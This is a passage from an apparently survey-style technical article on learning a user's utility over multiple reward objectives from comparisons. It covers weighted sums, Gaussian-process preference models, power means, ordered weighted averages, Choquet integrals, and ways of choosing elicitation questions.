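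The method needs on the order of $k \log(k/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. The agent's loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ times a factor that grows with the number of objectives. This guarantee is weak because the cube root means that if the user can detect differences a thousand times smaller, the bound falls only tenfold. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. Their results are theoretical, and they did not test them on people or simulated users.

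They do consider how to show a policy to a person. A single run isn't enough, because a policy that alternates between good and bad runs could look better or worse than it is. A random sample of runs may miss rare crashes. Their solution is to show at most $k + 1$ runs, each with a probability, whose average return exactly matches the policy's. For a trip to the airport, the user might compare a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so if travel time is the only difference, a user with a linear utility function must choose the drive, although many people with a plane to catch would take the subway.

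### Guiding a policy while it improves

Both methods assume that the agent can compute a good policy for any weights. But training one policy for a robot with many joints can take millions of steps, so the agent needs guidance on which policies to train. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) uses the user's answers to guide that choice.

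Their method first trains several policies in parallel, each on a different weighted sum. The user answers no questions in this phase, because Li and Guo found that early policies are so far from the Pareto front that comparing them misleads the user. The method then has the user compare two policies per round, favouring those that seem good or whose value to the user is uncertain. It uses the answers to estimate how much the user likes each reward vector, with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that doesn't assume a weighted sum. The method keeps the most promising policies, moves the training weights towards theirs, and continues training.

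Li and Guo tested this with 40 questions on seven simulated robot tasks and on managing a power network. In place of a user, they set a fixed target, usually a score of 10,000 on one objective, and measured how far the agent fell short of it. Cutting the questions from 20 to 10 made the results clearly worse on some tasks, while raising them to 40 helped little.

Li and Guo also replaced the Gaussian process with a method that learns weights. On a simulated four-legged robot, the two versions reached similar scores on the preferred objective, about 2,290 with the Gaussian process and 2,250 with weights. On a simulated humanoid whose user wanted forward speed, the scores were about 7,600 with the Gaussian process and 760 with weights. They conclude that learning weights is less reliable than learning preferences over reward vectors. Curvature cannot explain the difference on the humanoid,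 since a user who cares only about speed has a linear utility function.

Asking for the weights in advance didn't work well either, because the weights the user would have stated always lay outside the range that led training to the preferred policies. So a weight that correctly describes what somebody wants is not always the best one to train with.

When the user gave one objective 70% of the priority and the other 30%, the agent could usually find policies with a moderate bias. On the four-legged robot, however, the policies were more polarised and leaned towards the less preferred objective. Li and Guo suspect this happened because the task is difficult or because its two objectives interact in an unusual way.

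### When nobody has written down the objectives

The methods so far need a score for every objective, but there may be no formula for how careful a robot is. Learning the scores from comparisons too makes the weights ambiguous, because a weighted sum depends only on the product of each weight and its score. If one owner gives care a weight of 0.3 and another gives it 0.6 but scores it half as high, care adds the same amount to both owners' utility, so we can't tell from their comparisons which owner gives care more weight.

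Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by telling the annotator the weights. The annotator sees two short clips of behaviour and decides which is better if, say, speed counts for 30% and care for 70%. The system then looks for a reward vector $\hat r$ that explains the answers. The probability that the annotator prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$ under weights $w$ is

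$$P(a \succ b \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-w \cdot [\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)]\right)}.$$

Varying the weights from question to question separates the objectives. In the extreme case, the annotator considers one objective at a time. Mu and colleagues prove that such answers are enough to recover the whole Pareto front, including the parts that bend inward.

The trained agent takes weights as an input and can change its behaviour when they change. In a submarine treasure hunt and a task of collecting fruit with different nutrients, it did about as well, averaged across weights, as an agent trained on the true rewards. In energy storage and highway driving it did better. But the annotator was a program that computed the weighted sum from the true rewards, and it labelled 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 sets of weights in every round of feedback. A person would have to give 3,000 answers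 per round and apply somebody else's weights accurately each time. The method also doesn't learn which weights the owner wants, so somebody still has to choose them.

The problem gets harder when several people give feedback and disagree. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward model for each person, whom they call a teacher. In a simulated running task, for example, one teacher wants the agent to run fast and the other wants it to save energy. The agent trains a set of policies that give the teachers different weights, and the people involved choose from the set. As in Mu and colleagues' work, the system never learns these weights from feedback.

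Training a separate reward model for each teacher made a large difference. When Adikari and colleagues trained a single model on all the teachers' answers, the agent made almost no progress. An agent that maximised the plain average of the separate models also stayed at low scores. The full method came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. However, the comparison uses whichever policy in the set suits each teacher best, so it doesn't show that any single policy would satisfy both.

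Most of the teachers were programs, which answered 3,900 questions each by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. The method also worked when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. In a small trial, the researchers acted as two teachers and answered 200 questions each, in less than half an hour per teacher. An agent trained on one teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, one trained on the other's moved in a low crouch, and one trained on both learned a compromise. This shows that people can give enough feedback for the method to work, but these people knew the method and had instructions about what to prefer.

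### What comparisons reveal without weights

If the system knows neither the scores nor the weights, it can learn only the total utility of each behaviour from ordinary comparisons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask whether it could learn more if people had more answers to choose from. In their setting, a person comparing two behaviours can choose the first, choose the second, call them equal, or call them incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each behaviour is better in some respect and the person won't choose between them.

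In their model, the probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences in utility across objectives. The probability of "incomparable" rises as those differences spread further apart. If one robot is 5 points better on speed and 3 points worse on care, the sum is 2 and the differences are 8 points apart. Both numbers stay the same if the robot is instead 3 points worse on speed and 5 points better on care. With two objectives, the system can therefore learn how strongly they conflict, up to an unknown scale, but not which objective is which.

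With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well. For example, a gain of 1 on the first objective, a loss of 1 on the second and no change on the third have the same sum and spread as a gain of 1.15 on the first and losses of 0.58 on each of the others. Drago and colleagues prove that the agent can still recover the total, so it can always find the policy with the highest total utility. With two objectives, it can also find other policies on the true Pareto front, though perhaps not all of them. The guarantees for these other policies are weaker with three objectives and vacuous with four or more.

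Allowing the answer "incomparable" also makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves sensibly in clear-cut cases has a convex loss function, so a standard fitting procedure can get stuck at an estimate that isn't the best. The possible error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. A system that needs usable scores for both speed and care must therefore get more information, such as answers to separate questions about each objective or a formula from an engineer.

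### Linear weights for curved preferences

Now suppose the scores are known but the owner's utility is curved. It is the geometric mean of speed and care, while the system assumes a weighted sum. Near (9, 1), where this owner's exchange rate is a ninth, small trades suggest a weight on speed of 0.1. Near (4, 4) they suggest 0.5, and near (1, 9) they suggest 0.9. Each estimate correctly describes the owner's exchange rate near one pair of scores, but a weighted sum applies that rate everywhere.

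If the robot starts out fast and clumsy, the system learns a weight of 0.1. The robot then chooses to crawl, which has a geometric mean of 0 and is one of the five policies in the table. The owner would much prefer the steady policy, which has a geometric mean of 7. If the system next asks about slow robots and discards its older answers, the estimate jumps to 0.9 and the robot races, which also has a geometric mean of 0. Neither estimate leads the robot to the steady policy, the best of the five, although a weighted sum with equal weights would have selected it.

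Keeping all the answers doesn't fix this. The owner prefers (8, 1.2) to (9, 1), which under a weighted sum requires a weight on speed below 1/6. The owner also prefers (1.2, 8) to (1, 9), which requires a weight above 5/6. A system that rules out weights that conflict with an answer has none left after these two. A system with a logistic model settles on equal weights and treats the owner as inconsistent, because both answers are mistakes under those weights. Equal weights happen to select the steady policy from the table, but they would miss a similar compromise on a front that bends inward.

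The binary search of Shao and colleagues fails in another way. This owner values racing and crawling the same as doing nothing, and so values every mixture equally. The search stops at the first mixture it tries, and the estimated weights depend only on where it started.

A system can detect the problem by asking the mirrored question. If the owner chooses the balanced robot both times, and again when asked later, random error is an unlikely explanation.

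## Learning a curved utility function from comparisons

If an owner chooses the balanced robot in both mirrored questions, the system has to replace the weighted sum with a curved function. It can choose from almost any smooth function to fit the answers, or assume a family such as the power means and estimate a few parameters. The flexible approach assumes less about the owner but gives little guidance about outcomes unlike those the owner has already judged.

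### A Gaussian process over utility functions

The usual flexible model comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before the owner answers anything, the model treats the utilities of any list of reward vectors as draws from a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance between the utilities of two vectors depends on how far apart the vectors are:

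$$K(r, r') = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2} \lVert r - r' \rVert^2\right).$$

Similar outcomes therefore have similar utilities, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

The model also needs a rule for noisy answers. Chu and Ghahramani assume that the owner misjudges each utility by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ is then

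$$P(a \succ b \mid u) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probit model, and its curve looks much like the logistic one.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers, but the resulting distribution has no exact formula. Chu and Ghahramani first find its peak, the most probable list of utilities $\mathbf{u}$ for the outcomes the owner has judged. They do this by minimising

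$$S(\mathbf{u}) = -\sum_{k} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{u}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{u},$$

where $z_k$ is the scaled difference in utility for the $k$-th answer, with the chosen outcome first, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances. The first term is large if the utilities make the owner's answers improbable. The second is large if they differ sharply between similar outcomes. The function is convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum. They then approximate the whole distribution by a normal distribution centred on the peak, a step known as the Laplace approximation. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outcomes, however many comparisons the owner makes among them.

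Suppose $\kappa$ = 1/9 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, and the owner has chosen the steady robot, (4, 4), over the rushing one, (9, 1), once. The most probable utilities are then 0.35 for the steady robot and −0.35 for the rushing one, and the predicted probability that the owner makes the same choice next time rises from 50% to 73%.

A Gaussian process has no parameter for curvature. An analyst has to calculate the exchange rate at a given outcome by dividing the slope of the estimated utility in one objective by its slope in the other. Error-free choices between outcomes that involve no risk reveal only how a person ranks them. The spacing between the utilities, which matters under ESR, therefore comes from the assumptions about noise and smoothness.

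### Keeping the estimate monotone

After that single answer, the model estimates the utility of (5, 5) at 0.30, below the 0.35 for (4, 4), although (5, 5) is better on both objectives. The estimate is lower because (5, 5) is some distance from the outcome the owner liked and slightly closer to the one the owner rejected. The estimate for (20, 20) is practically zero because that outcome resembles neither, so the model relies on its prior.

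Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, propose two remedies. The first replaces the zero prior mean with a linear one that gives every objective the same weight. The Gaussian process then models only how the owner's utility differs from this weighted sum. If the prior mean is one tenth of the average score, the same answer gives estimates of 0.78 for (4, 4), 0.82 for (5, 5) and 2 for (20, 20), which are in the right order. The estimated function can still curve, because enough answers outweigh the prior. But the equal weights are only a guess, and in their simulations the linear mean helped at first and hurt later, so they stop using it after the first few questions.

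Their second remedy adds comparisons that the owner never sees. For each outcome in the questions, the system records that it loses to the best possible point and beats the worst. If both scores run from 0 to 10, for example, (4, 4) loses to (10, 10) and beats (0, 0). Unlike the linear mean, these virtual comparisons assume nothing about the owner except that more is better. They pull the estimate up towards (10, 10) and down towards (0, 0), but they don't compare (5, 5) with (4, 4), so small reversals can remain.

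### Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, use this model to question a user while an agent is learning. Their algorithm extends Interactive Thompson Sampling, which learns linear weights, to any smooth utility function. It uses a zero prior mean and handles monotonicity separately, by discarding any option that is worse than another on at least one objective and better on none.

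In each round, the agent draws a guess at each option's average reward vector and removes the dominated options. It then draws two utility functions from the Gaussian process and finds the best remaining option under each. If both functions pick the same option, the agent uses it without asking the user anything. If they pick different options, the answer to a comparison would matter, so the agent asks the user to compare the two reward vectors, unless a statistical test can't yet distinguish the two options' observed rewards. As the estimate improves, the two functions disagree less often, so the agent asks fewer questions.

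The first test has five options with average rewards of (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The simulated user's utility is 6.25 times the product of the two averages, so the balanced option is worth 1 and the next best are worth 0.56. No weighted sum ranks the balanced option first, so Interactive Thompson Sampling kept losing utility without slowing. The new algorithm lost little more than ordinary Thompson sampling given the true utility function from the start. The new algorithm also learned to choose well when utility was the minimum of the two averages.

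Roijers and colleagues then generated random problems with 20 options, two objectives and cubic utility functions. After 1,500 rounds, the algorithm had lost 5.8% more utility than the version with the true function. When they made the user unavailable for 20 rounds after each answer, the algorithm asked fewer than half as many questions, and after 500 rounds it had lost 39% more utility than the version with the true function.

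The method fell further behind the version given the true utility function with four and six objectives, because a function of more variables takes more answers to learn. Errors in the user's judgement of up to 10% of the best option's utility made little difference, but at 20% a series of wrong answers sometimes sent the agent back to a worse option. All the users were simulated, and the algorithm has no theoretical guarantee. It applies utility to average rewards, so it suits users who judge results by their average.

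Later work keeps the general approach and refines how the agent asks questions. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) give the agent separate budgets for questions and trials, and have it plan when to ask. This agent found the best option more often than agents that asked at fixed intervals. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still uses Chu and Ghahramani's type of model for the user's utility, and adds another Gaussian process for each objective to predict the scores of untested designs.

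### Fitting a power mean

A power mean for two objectives has only two unknowns, p and one weight, plus the consistency parameter $\tau$ if answers are noisy. The same formula applies at all scores, so an estimate of p from robots with scores below 10 can also be used to rank robots with scores of 20. This is useful if the owner's preferences have this form, but misleading otherwise.

Pardeshi and colleagues estimate these parameters with their logistic model of noisy choices. Their algorithm relies on the fact that the problem is much easier once p is fixed. An owner with a positive p prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

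$$\sum_i w_i \left(a_i^{\,p} - b_i^{\,p}\right) > 0,$$

and with a negative p the inequality is reversed. Either way, it is linear in the weights. The system can therefore raise all scores to the power p and treat each answer as a cut through the set of possible weights, as it would for a weighted sum.

For example, suppose the owner prefers (4, 4) to both (9, 1) and (1, 9), but prefers both of these to (2.5, 2.5). The following weights on speed fit the answers:

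| p | Fits the first two answers | Fits all four answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| −1 | 0.16 to 0.84 | none |

The first two answers rule out a p of 1/2 or more. The last two rule out values below about −0.3, because an owner with that much curvature would choose (2.5, 2.5). Four error-free answers to well-chosen questions can therefore narrow p to a fairly small range.

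When answers are noisy, the algorithm searches for the parameters that make them most probable. It tries 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each value, it adjusts the weights and $\tau$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the fit. It keeps the value of p with the best fit. Gradient descent converged slowly for some weights, so the algorithm starts it from one point near each corner of the set of possible weights and one in the middle. The search takes about half an hour on one graphics processor.

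The grid includes values above 1, for owners who prefer lopsided outcomes to balanced ones. But it stops at −3.5, so the algorithm will underestimate the curvature if an owner cares only about the lowest score.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from a nonprofit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how much each of 18 stakeholders, such as donors, volunteers and staff, would value sending a donation to each possible recipient, so each option is a list of 18 numbers. A simulated decision maker with random weights and a p of −1.62 compared pairs of options, with logistic noise. With more data, the learned weights moved closer to the true ones and the fitted function predicted error-free choices better. When the answers were very noisy, the function predicted the error-free choices much better than the noisy ones, which suggests that it had learned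 the underlying preference despite the noise.

### Why negative exponents are hard to recover

The estimates of p itself varied more, and more so at −1.62 than at 1.62, perhaps because a change in p affects the fit less when p is negative. As p falls, the lowest score increasingly determines the power mean, and once it dominates, lowering p further changes little. Suppose an owner with equal weights and $\tau$ = 3.5 compares (8, 1.2) with (9, 1). The owner chooses (8, 1.2) with probability 43% if p = 1, 63% if p = −1 and 65% if p = −3. Telling −1 from −3 with any confidence would take more than a thousand answers to this question.

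However, this cannot fully explain the difference between −1.62 and 1.62, because the formula also flattens at high p, where the highest score dominates. The power mean of a set of scores at −p is the reciprocal of the power mean of their reciprocals at p, so the two directions mirror each other exactly. The remaining difference presumably comes from the data. If the lowest of the 18 values differs widely between options while the highest values are close together, the lowest value decides most comparisons whatever the exact p.

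How much the answers reveal about p also depends on which options are compared. Pardeshi and colleagues paired options at random, and many such pairs reveal little about p. If the owner in the example compares (1.5, 1.5) with (9, 1) instead, the probability of choosing the balanced option is 35% at p = −1 and 65% at p = −3, so a few dozen answers can distinguish the two values.

### What the guarantee covers

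Pardeshi and colleagues also prove how many comparisons are enough to learn a power mean. Let $d$ be the number of objectives and $n$ the number of error-free comparisons. If the weights are unknown, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of new comparisons that the fitted function predicts wrongly exceeds the lowest share possible for any power mean by at most

$$16 \sqrt{\frac{8\,(d \log_2 d + 1) \ln(n+1) + \ln(8/\delta)}{n}}.$$

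The number of comparisons needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $d \log d$, or only with $\log d$ if the weights are known. Random errors raise this number, for example by a factor of about four if a quarter of the answers are wrong. The result shows that adding objectives doesn't make learning hopeless, but the formula is far too conservative for planning. With two objectives and 95% confidence, it requires about ten million comparisons to guarantee an excess error below ten percentage points.

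The guarantee also limits only wrongly predicted comparisons, not the error in p. If the owner judges only pairs in which one robot is better on both objectives, every p predicts every answer correctly, so the estimate could be any value of p.

The guarantee also does not limit the harm from acting on the estimate. Suppose that only one comparison in a hundred sets a balanced robot against a lopsided one, and that curvature decides only those comparisons. A weighted sum that gets all of them wrong and all the others right has an error rate of 1%. But an agent that optimises this weighted sum discards the robots that are worse on both objectives and chooses among the rest, where the errors are. It may then pick the lopsided robot every time. The proof assumes that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the old ones, and optimisation breaks that assumption.

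Finally, the guarantee compares the fitted function with the best power mean, which may still describe the owner badly. The owner's answers can still be useful when the assumed family is wrong. *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022), whose method consults the user only once, found that a mismatch between the assumed and true utility functions reduced the benefit of asking, but a significant part of the benefit remained.

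### Ordered weighted averages

Some families can resist imbalance and still be linear in all their parameters, so that they need no search over p. The simplest is the ordered weighted average. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives each position a weight:

$$\mathrm{OWA}_v(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k\, r_{(k)}, \qquad r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}.$$

The weights $v_k$ add up to one. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum. Weights that decrease from the lowest score to the highest favour balanced scores.

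Suppose the lower score has a weight of 0.7. The rushing robot, (9, 1), then gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4, and the steady one gets 4. For a general weight $v_1$ on the lower score, the rushing robot gets $9 - 8v_1$, so an owner who prefers the steady robot has a $v_1$ above 5/8. As with a weighted sum, each answer gives a linear inequality.

A single choice among several options can reveal even more. Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion*, learn the weights from a person's past decisions instead of asking questions. In their example, a decision maker picks one of four plans, each with a cost in three scenarios. The sorted costs, from highest to lowest, are (21, 15, 14), (20, 16, 11), (19, 17, 13) and (18, 18, 13), and the decision maker picks the first plan. If higher costs never get less weight than lower ones,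 only the weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) explain the choice. They constructed the example to have a unique answer, but real choices usually leave a range of possible weights. When past decisions conflict, their method selects the weights that come closest to explaining each of them. In simulations it compared well with a method based on pairwise comparisons, especially when the decision maker was inconsistent.

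The ordered weighted average has a kink where the scores are equal, while a power mean bends smoothly. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower score, an owner whose robot scores higher on speed than on care would give up 2.3 points of speed for a point of care. In the opposite case, the owner would give up only 0.43. A dislike of imbalance therefore shows up in small trades around a balanced outcome, which it hardly does under a power mean. For example, (4.4, 3.6) gets 3.84, clearly less than the 4 for (4, 4).

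On either side of the kink, however, the exchange rate is constant. The same owner would prefer (100, 1) to (30, 30), because the first scores 30.7 and the second 30. The geometric mean reverses this ranking, scoring them 10 and 30. Unless the lowest score has all the weight, a large enough gain in speed can make up for any loss of care, so an ordered weighted average still accepts this kind of extreme trade-off but requires a larger gain.

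### Choquet integrals

An ordered weighted average also doesn't depend on which objective gets which score. It gives (9, 1) and (1, 9) the same value, so it can't represent an owner who cares more about bottles than speed. The Choquet integral can represent this owner because it assigns a number between 0 and 1, called a capacity, to every group of objectives. The capacity of a group is the value of scoring 1 on its members and 0 on all other objectives. The group of all objectives has a capacity of 1, and adding an objective to a group never lowers its capacity.

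With two objectives, the integral starts from the lower score and adds the gap between the scores times the capacity of the objective that is ahead. If speed has a capacity of 0.3 and care has 0.5, the rushing robot gets 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and its mirror image gets 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5:

| Robot | Ordered weighted average, 0.7 on the lower score | Choquet integral, capacities 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
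| (9, 1) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 9) | 3.4 | 5 |

If the two capacities add up to one, the integral is a weighted sum. Here they add up to 0.8, and the shortfall represents the owner's dislike of imbalance. If the capacities are equal, the integral is an ordered weighted average.

Comparisons again give linear inequalities. Choosing (4, 4) over (9, 1) means the capacity of speed is below 3/8, and choosing (1, 9) over (4, 4) means the capacity of care is above 3/8. To measure the capacities exactly, an analyst can vary the balanced robot until the owner is indifferent. This owner is indifferent between (9, 1) and (3.4, 3.4), and between (1, 9) and (5, 5).

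The number of unknown capacities grows quickly with the number of objectives, from six for three objectives to 1,022 for ten. Allowing interactions only between pairs of objectives reduces the 1,022 to 54. The Choquet integral has constant exchange rates as long as the order of the scores stays the same, so it too can rank (100, 1) above (30, 30).

Both functions have one practical advantage over the power mean. If an engineer adds 10 to every score, every outcome's value rises by 10 and the owner's parameters stay the same, whereas the power mean would need a different p to fit the owner. But both functions depend on whether speed or care has the lower score, so the two objectives need a common scale. If the engineer changes the units of speed alone, the parameters no longer fit.

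### Acting on a curved estimate

Once the system has estimated the utility function, the agent must find a policy that maximises it. If the function is a weighted sum, standard algorithms compute the value of a situation recursively, from the immediate reward and the value of the situations that may follow. They can ignore the rewards the agent has already received.

Under ESR, a curved utility function breaks this recursion, because the best action also depends on past reward. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, restore it by making the accumulated reward $R$ part of the situation. Without discounting, the value of being in state $s$ with $t$ steps left is

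$$V(s, R, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V\big(s',\, R + r(s,a),\, t-1\big), \qquad V(s, R, 0) = u(R).$$

The algorithm applies the utility function only at the end, when the total reward is known. Because the accumulated reward can take very many values, the algorithm rounds it down to a grid. Peng and colleagues prove that, for smooth utility functions, the result is close to the best possible if the grid is fine enough. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and at most one point per step on each objective, a grid with one-point spacing has about ten thousand cells for two objectives and ten billion for five.

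The algorithm was tested on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, with one objective per queue. With two queues and the geometric mean as utility, it scored 7.6, while the best alternative scored 6.4 and an agent that maximised an equally weighted sum scored 0. With a power mean of p = 0.9, which is nearly linear, the algorithm scored 9.6 and the weighted-sum agent scored 7.8. When utility was the minimum of two queues, the algorithm scored 3.0, less than the 4.1 scored by an agent that served each queue for half the time. The grid in these tests was coarser than the guarantee requires.

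Kim and colleagues also track the accumulated reward, but they turn each step's reward into the amount by which it raises utility:

$$\tilde r = u(R + r) - u(R).$$

Suppose utility is the geometric mean and the next action adds (0, 3) to the agent's totals. If the agent has accumulated (4, 1), the action raises utility from 2 to 4, so the reward is 2. If the agent has accumulated (4, 4), the same action raises utility from 4 to 5.3, so the reward is 1.3. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, so the agent can use ordinary algorithms, including those that learn from old records without further trials.

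Under SER, which applies utility to the average return, the value of an action depends on everything else the policy does. Kim and colleagues therefore optimise the whole policy at once, by choosing how often it takes each action in each situation. This is a convex problem if the utility function is concave. Power means with p of at most 1 are concave, as are ordered weighted averages whose weights fall from the lowest score to the highest. A function estimated with a Gaussian process may have several peaks, and an algorithm could stop at one that isn't the highest.

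Each answer from the owner also means more computation in the recursion of Peng and colleagues. A new estimate of p changes the utility of nearly every final total, so the agent has to recompute all the values. The algorithm of Roijers and colleagues avoids this recomputation because it chooses from a fixed list of options and only has to re-rank them. A robot that must learn a new policy after every answer could need hours of training between questions.

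One way to reduce this training is to reuse what the agent has already learned. Deschamps and colleagues train a single network on a sequence of curved utility functions. They divide the space of possible returns into cells, compute the average utility in each cell, and use these averages to strengthen or weaken the network's connections, so that similar utility functions use similar parts of the network. In a task with three objectives, the agent's average utility across 100 sampled utility functions was 0.77 at the end of training, compared with 0.51 for the same learner without this adjustment of connections. Successive estimates of one owner's utility would probably differ less from each other than these random functions do, which should make reuse easier.

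But in a harder task with six objectives, the addition made no difference. All the agents settled on a policy for the first utility function and kept it when the function changed. If that happened to an agent questioning its owner, later answers would improve its estimate of the owner's utility function without changing what it does.

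## Choosing the questions and putting them to people

People tire of answering questions, and a robot that has to retrain after each answer can ask only a few. The questions it should ask depend on what it needs to learn. A system can ignore much of the utility function if it only has to find the owner's favourite policy, but not if it has to predict the owner's choices in new situations. When the system is learning curvature, these two aims can lead to very different questions.

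### Searching for the best option

The most common rule for choosing what to try next is expected improvement, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018). It needs a model, such as a Gaussian process, that gives each option an estimated utility and a standard deviation. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) adapts the rule to comparisons by measuring each candidate against the option the user currently likes most. If the candidate's estimated utility is higher than the favourite's by $d$ (negative if it is lower) and has standard deviation $s$, the expected improvement is

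$$\mathrm{EI} = d\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. This is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the favourite, counting zero whenever it doesn't.

Suppose the favourite is the steady robot, with a utility of 7. The system estimates the brisk robot's utility at 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the slow robot's at 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected improvements over the favourite are 0.04 and 0.40, so the system shows the owner the slow robot next. Its estimated utility is lower, but it is more likely to be much better than the favourite.

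Expected improvement suits experiments that measure utility directly, but a comparison shows only which option is better. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, show that with comparisons, expected improvement can fail to reach the best option however many questions the system asks. They instead choose the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, and prove that under certain conditions the gap in utility from the best option shrinks to zero as the system asks more questions.

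Another rule, the knowledge gradient, scores a question by how much the answer should raise the expected utility of the system's final recommendation. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) applies this idea to comparisons of outcome vectors. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for the knowledge gradient, which earlier researchers had thought intractable. When answers contain no errors, the knowledge gradient matches the rule of Astudillo and colleagues.

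### How a good choice can hide the curvature

Suppose the robot can learn the same five policies as before: crawling (0, 10), slow (4, 9), steady (7, 7), brisk (9, 4) and racing (10, 0). The owner's weights are known to be equal, and p is known only to be at most 1. The steady policy is best at every possible p. It always scores 7, while the next-best policies, slow and brisk, score 6.5 at p = 1 and less at lower p. No answer could change the recommendation, so every question has a knowledge gradient of zero and the system can stop asking.

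The owner gets the right robot, but the system has learned nothing about p. If the robot moves to a building where its only options are to rush, earning (9, 1), or to go steadily, earning (4, 4), the right choice depends on whether p is above 1/2, and the system has to guess.

A system that maximises information gain would not have stopped. The information gain of a question is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_u\big[H(\text{answer} \mid u)\big],$$

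where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *ROIAL* (2020), which applies the rule to people's preferences between ways of walking in an exoskeleton, gives a helpful interpretation. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how uncertain the user would be. The best questions are therefore hard for the system to predict but easy for the user to answer.

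Suppose p is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1, and the owner answers by the logistic model with τ = 3.5. The table shows how often the owner would choose the balanced robot, which comes first in each question:

| Question | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) or (4.4, 3.6) | 50% | 50% | 51% | 0.00 bits |
| (7, 7) or (9, 4) | 56% | 63% | 69% | 0.01 bits |
| (4, 4) or (9, 1) | 31% | 73% | 94% | 0.24 bits |

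The system can't predict the answer to the first question, but the owner would be just as unsure, so asking it is useless. The third question is about 27 times as informative as the second, but the system can ask it only if it is allowed to show robots that are not currently available. Although the third question seems pointless today, it is the one worth asking unless the robot will never leave its present building, in which case the answer is worthless.

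### Pairs, rankings and clusters

A system can also learn more from each new option by changing how people respond to it. Zintgraf and colleagues choose each new policy by expected improvement and compare several response formats. In the pairwise format, the person compares the new policy with the winner of the previous comparison. In the ranking format, they insert it into an ordered list of all the policies so far. In the clustering format, they pick the best policy and sort the others into groups, such as good and bad. In a fourth format, they rank only the top few.

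Suppose an owner ranks four robots (4, 4), (9, 1), (1, 9) and (2.5, 2.5) from best to worst, and (4, 4) is in the first pair. In the pairwise format, (4, 4) wins every comparison. Its wins over the two lopsided robots show that p is below 1/2, but its win over (2.5, 2.5) shows nothing about p because (4, 4) is better on both objectives. From these comparisons alone, the owner's p could be −0.2 or −20.

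A ranking of the same four robots also places (9, 1) and (1, 9) above (2.5, 2.5), which rules out values of p below about −0.3. Clustering gives the same limits if the owner labels (9, 1) and (1, 9) good and (2.5, 2.5) bad. Only the ranking shows that the owner prefers (9, 1) to (1, 9) and so gives speed more weight.

Zintgraf and colleagues' system would never show (2.5, 2.5), because it shows only policies that could be best for somebody. This reduces the number of questions needed to find a favourite, but it prevents this way of putting a lower bound on p.

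In their simulations, each user's utility was a weighted sum of randomly drawn curves, one for each of five objectives. Some curves were cubic and others rose in smooth steps. Over 100 runs, every other format led to better policies than pairwise comparison, especially when the answers were noisy. Ranking usually did best, though with a lot of noise its lead over clustering and partial ranking was not significant. The model used only neighbouring pairs from each ranking, so ranking gave it no more comparisons than the pairwise format did, but those comparisons covered more of the utility function.

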